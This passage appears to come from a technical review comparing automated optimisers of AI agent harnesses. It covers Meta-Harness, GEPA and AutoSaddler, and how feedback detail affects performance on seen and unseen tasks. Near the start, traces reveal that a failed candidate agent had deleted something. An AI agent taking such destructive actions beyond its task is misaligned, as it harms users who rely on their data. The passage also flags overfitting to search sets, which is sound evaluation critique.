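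Three more changes to the prompt or control logic scored below the starting harness. The best candidate of the search came in round seven, when the proposer left the existing logic alone and added to the first prompt a description of the computer, including its files, programming languages and installed tools.

The proposer needed the old code to detect that both failed versions shared an instruction, and the traces to identify what the agent had deleted. With only a score for each version, it might have discarded two harmless bug fixes.

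But the pass rates are weak evidence for this diagnosis. All four are multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 trials per candidate. The standard error of the difference between two pass rates is then about seven percentage points, larger than either of the first two falls. If the starting harness and the first six candidates were equally good, the starting harness would have the highest pass rate one time in seven by chance. The proposer's explanation is plausible, but an automatic developer can also find convincing explanations for differences that are due to chance.

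### Two further comparisons

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a system that also has Claude Code rewrite harnesses, but rewards safety and low token use as well as accuracy. Its best reported accuracies on text classification were 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with summaries and 57.0% with full traces. There are good reasons not to count this as a replication of the earlier result, although it looks like one.

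The system uses the same loop as Meta-Harness, and its figures are nearly the same. The 41.0% and 57.0% are close to the earlier best accuracies of 41.3% and 56.7%. The 34.9% equals the earlier median for summaries, although Mukherjee and Tanjim present it as a best accuracy. They give no details of the runs. Their search sets contain 50 examples, each graded right or wrong, so the accuracy from one evaluation must be a multiple of 2%, and none of the three figures is. The finished system also averages 73.0% on their text-classification test across 12 models, far above the 57.0% that was supposedly the best accuracy during the search.

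A larger experiment in the same paper, however, found almost no difference in average accuracy. Over 17 domains, accuracy averaged 63.9% when the proposer received a single combined score instead of traces, compared with 64.1% for the full system. In text classification the gap was two points, and in programming the version without traces was more than seven points better. Average safety was higher with traces, but only because of one of the three safety domains. The version without traces did slightly better in the other two.

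The proposer in that experiment also had a file for each domain with suggested strategies and common failures. It may have needed the traces less because these files already contained much of what it could have learned from them. When the researchers kept the traces and removed most of these hints in two domains, the combined score for accuracy, safety and token use fell by 6% in one and rose by 20% in the other. Hints and traces may therefore partly substitute for each other.

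*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test. Its agent must move through simulated surroundings to reach a target object, so it does act over many steps. An optimiser revised the agent's harness ten times, with or without the traces and the history of earlier revisions. The table gives the success rates on the search set.

| Optimiser's information | Success rate | Episodes out of 30 |
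|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 60.0% | 18 |
| Current harness and its score | 63.3% | 19 |
| Traces, no revision history | 66.7% | 20 |
| Revision history, no traces | 70.0% | 21 |
| Traces and revision history | 76.7% | 23 |

The order agrees with the result for Meta-Harness and suggests that knowing which edits have already failed also helps. But removing the traces lowered the score by only two episodes and removing the history by only three, and differences this small could easily be chance. The paper gives no comparable figures for new episodes.

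### GEPA and the case for compact feedback

GEPA, the prompt optimiser that served as a rival to AT-AT, needs much less material. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from the observation that a numerical reward throws away most of what a trial reveals. A program that fails to compile may get a reward of zero, but the compiler has also produced a message that identifies the mistake. GEPA passes such messages on:

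1. It picks one of its current prompts, runs it on a small batch of training tasks and records the traces.
2. A feedback function returns a score for each trial, along with any text the grader produced, such as an error message or a failed criterion.
3. A language model reads the prompt, traces, scores and text, reflects on what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless the average score improves.
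5. It scores the surviving prompts on a separate set of tasks, and at the end returns the one with the highest average there.

If a system uses different prompts for different steps, GEPA revises them in turn.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise in proportion to the number of tasks on which each prompt is best, so it sometimes revises one that doesn't have the best average. Suppose that, in a set of six tasks, one prompt for the support agent handles only the four simple cancellations and another handles only the two combined requests. The first has the better average, but GEPA keeps both because the second handles requests that the first doesn't. It revises the first prompt two thirds of the time. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

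The lessons can be specific. In one system that answers questions by searching twice, the starting prompt for the second search named only its inputs and output. GEPA's version explained that the second query should look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the second query should name the region.

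Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other prompt optimisers and with GRPO, which changes the model's weights. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of question answering, mathematics, fact checking, following instructions and protecting private data.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO | 48.9% | Not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8% | 58.7% |
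| TextGrad | Not tested | 59.1% |
| GEPA | 54.9% | 65.2% |

GRPO used 24,000 trials per benchmark. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them to compare prompts rather than to learn from. GEPA's lead over GRPO was largest on HotpotQA, at 19 points, but GRPO scored six points higher on the AIME mathematics competition. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, so their benefit was not limited to the model they were developed for.

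These results show that an automatic developer can learn a lot from a few trials, but they don't show that summaries are enough. GEPA's language model reads the actual traces of the current batch but lacks the full record of earlier batches, whose lessons are kept mainly in the wording of the prompts. The comparison with GRPO also changes both the kind of feedback and the part of the system that the optimiser can edit at once.

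Lee and colleagues estimated how much text one evaluation produces in six methods that use a language model to improve a prompt or program: GEPA, OPRO, Feedback Descent, TextGrad, AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover. Each estimate is for the largest setting in the paper that introduced the method.

| Method | Feedback for the optimiser | Tokens per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Past solutions and scores | 2,000 |
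| GEPA | Reflections on traces | 8,000 |
| Feedback Descent | Comparisons and written feedback | 12,000 |
| TextGrad | Written feedback on the current version | 15,000 |
| AlphaEvolve | Earlier programs and scores | 22,000 |
| TTT-Discover | Part of the previous solution | 26,000 |
| Meta-Harness | All code, scores and traces | 10,000,000 |

By this measure, Meta-Harness has 1,250 times as much feedback as GEPA. However, an evaluation can generate ten million tokens, while the proposer reads only the files it selects. The figures also depend on the tasks, since hours of work at a command line leave a longer record than answering a question with two searches.

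In the classification experiment, GEPA's harnesses had a median accuracy of 32.6% and a best of 40.2%, slightly worse than independent guessing. The small amount of feedback may be one reason. Another may be that GEPA was designed to improve prompts, while this task required a program for storing and selecting examples.

### Full traces and unseen tasks

The classification harness that Meta-Harness found also worked on nine new datasets, averaging 73.1% accuracy compared with 70.2% for ACE. A harness for retrieving solved mathematics problems raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but it beat ordinary keyword search by only 1.3 points.

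For agents that act over many steps, Lee and colleagues have no such evidence. On Terminal-Bench 2, their harness passed 76.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the harnesses the search started from. But they used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final measurement. They argue that the benchmark is too small to split, and they checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks. Such a check can find a hard-coded answer, but not a general-looking rule that happens to suit these tasks.

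In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-Harness, GEPA and their own method on unseen tasks. Their main benchmark, GAIA2, simulates several people's smartphones, and the agent handles requests involving each person's messages, calendar and other data. The optimisers worked with some people's phones, and the researchers tested the resulting agents on other people's. For SWE-Bench Pro, they tested on software projects that the optimisers had not used. The agents and optimisers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and each figure is the average of three test runs.

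| Harness | GAIA2, largest test set (112 tasks) | GAIA2, all (300 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro (237 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2 (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.5% | 53.0% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| GEPA | 47.9% | 54.6% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Meta-Harness | 51.5% | 53.2% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| AutoSaddler | 60.7% | 62.0% | 46.9% | 50.0% |

On the largest GAIA2 test set, the harness that Meta-Harness produced scored the same as the unmodified agent, and GEPA's scored 3.6 points lower. Access to full traces was therefore not enough to produce improvements that carried over to new tasks. Scores on this set varied by about five points between runs, so Meta-Harness may have helped or harmed the agent slightly, but a large gain is unlikely.

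The tables in *AutoSaddler* support the gains stated in its introduction, which are 9.0, 9.6 and 10.0 points over the unmodified harnesses and 7.4, 4.4 and 6.7 points over the better of the two rivals. One paragraph of the results gives figures for SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2 that don't match the tables. Most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro comes from one project, Ansible, where the pass rate rose from 40.6% to 58.0%. On another project, Element-web, GEPA did slightly better than AutoSaddler.

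The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Meta-Harness. Park and colleagues had to adapt it to GAIA2 themselves, and they ran each optimiser only once for the main results. AutoSaddler learned from a training set and chose its final harness on a separate development set. Meta-Harness doesn't split its tasks this way, so they gave it both sets together, and it chose its final harness on tasks whose traces it had already analysed. Meta-Harness normally works like this, but a team could easily add a separate set for the final choice.

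AutoSaddler reached its best score on the development set after learning from 147 traces, while Meta-Harness used 1,400 and ended about 11 points lower. In each round, AutoSaddler runs the current harness on a small batch of training tasks. A coding agent then investigates the failures in the traces and the source code, considers other possible causes, and writes a patch. The agent must choose from a list of permitted changes to prompts, tools and control logic. Early rounds allow only changes to what the code does, and later rounds allow only changes to text, such as instructions and tool descriptions.

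AutoSaddler then reruns the batch, and if the patch has helped, it tries the new harness on the development set. Another session compares the traces from before and after, sorts the tasks into fixed, broken, still failing and still passing, and records lessons. A third session uses these lessons to combine parts of earlier versions into the next harness. This is similar to how the shop uses capability and regression suites, except that agents do the diagnosis and editing.

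### Properties of usable feedback

A usable report on the postcode fault might state only that, in 12 of 30 trials with genuine customers, verify_identity rejected a postcode because it contained a space. The report locates the fault in one tool call, gives its cause, shows that it recurs, and concerns something the shop can edit. Ten million tokens of traces may contain the same information, but the optimiser still has to find it. The experiments can test how much each of the report's four properties matters.

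Scores show which tasks failed but not which step went wrong. The classification experiment suggests that scores alone are too little for an optimiser, while the larger experiment in *MoMHa* suggests that they can be enough if it already has good hints. None of these studies gave an optimiser the location of a fault without any evidence of its cause, so their results don't show how much each one helps. A simple test would be to add only the number of the first wrong step to the scores. Even with full traces, an optimiser may look for the fault in the wrong place, as the models in Zheng and colleagues' tests usually did on long traces.

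Park and colleagues tested how much a deeper search for causes helps. In one version of AutoSaddler, they replaced the investigation with a single request to a language model, which read the trace and the result and gave a reason for the failure. The coding agent then used that reason to write a patch. The pass rate on GAIA2 fell from 62.0% to 57.8%. After 25 rounds, 5 patches had improved their batch, compared with 13 for the full method.

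This agrees with the finding that summaries lose useful detail, but with the short diagnoses the agent still did almost five points better than without any optimisation. The difference from the full method could also be due to chance. A second run of the full method reached only 58.6%, so two runs of the same method differed almost as much as the two versions did.

The strongest evidence concerns recurrence and comes from an experiment in which Park and colleagues removed both the development set and the session that compares traces before and after a patch. The optimiser could still investigate every failure in detail, but it used only the training tasks to decide which patches to keep. The pass rate fell to 50.6%, below the unmodified agent's 53.0%. On the largest test set it fell to 44.9%, nearly seven points below the unmodified agent.

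The two versions fixed old failures at similar rates on the development set, but the version without these checks broke more tasks that the agent had originally passed. In round 20, for example, it added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it in many cases where the ordinary message tool had worked. The share of broken tasks rose from 8% to 22%. A single failed trace, however detailed, can't show whether a fault is common or whether a repair will break other tasks.

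Overfitting can also begin after real improvement. In several runs in *EMHO*, later revisions kept or raised the score on the search set while the score on new episodes levelled off or fell. The paper's headline results for new episodes are the best from any round, so they are somewhat optimistic. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the version on a development set and measuring it once on a third set.

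Feedback also has to concern something the optimiser can edit and does try to edit. Without the list of permitted changes and the order for trying them, AutoSaddler scored 56.9% on GAIA2. It could change the code, but 91.5% of its patches changed only text. In the full method, patches that added a tool improved their batch 83% of the time. Code changes fixed about as many failures as text changes (55% compared with 58%) and broke fewer tasks (8% compared with 17%). AT-AT's gain on telephone support also depended on being allowed to do more than reword descriptions.

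Changing only the prompts is sometimes enough. GEPA does this, and it raised the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro by five points, while Meta-Harness, which could rewrite the code, lowered it by two. If the support agent fails because its instructions are unclear, a few traces and a prompt optimiser may be enough to solve the problem. If verify_identity rejects valid postcodes that contain spaces, the optimiser might add an instruction to remove the spaces, but repairing the tool would help every agent that uses it.
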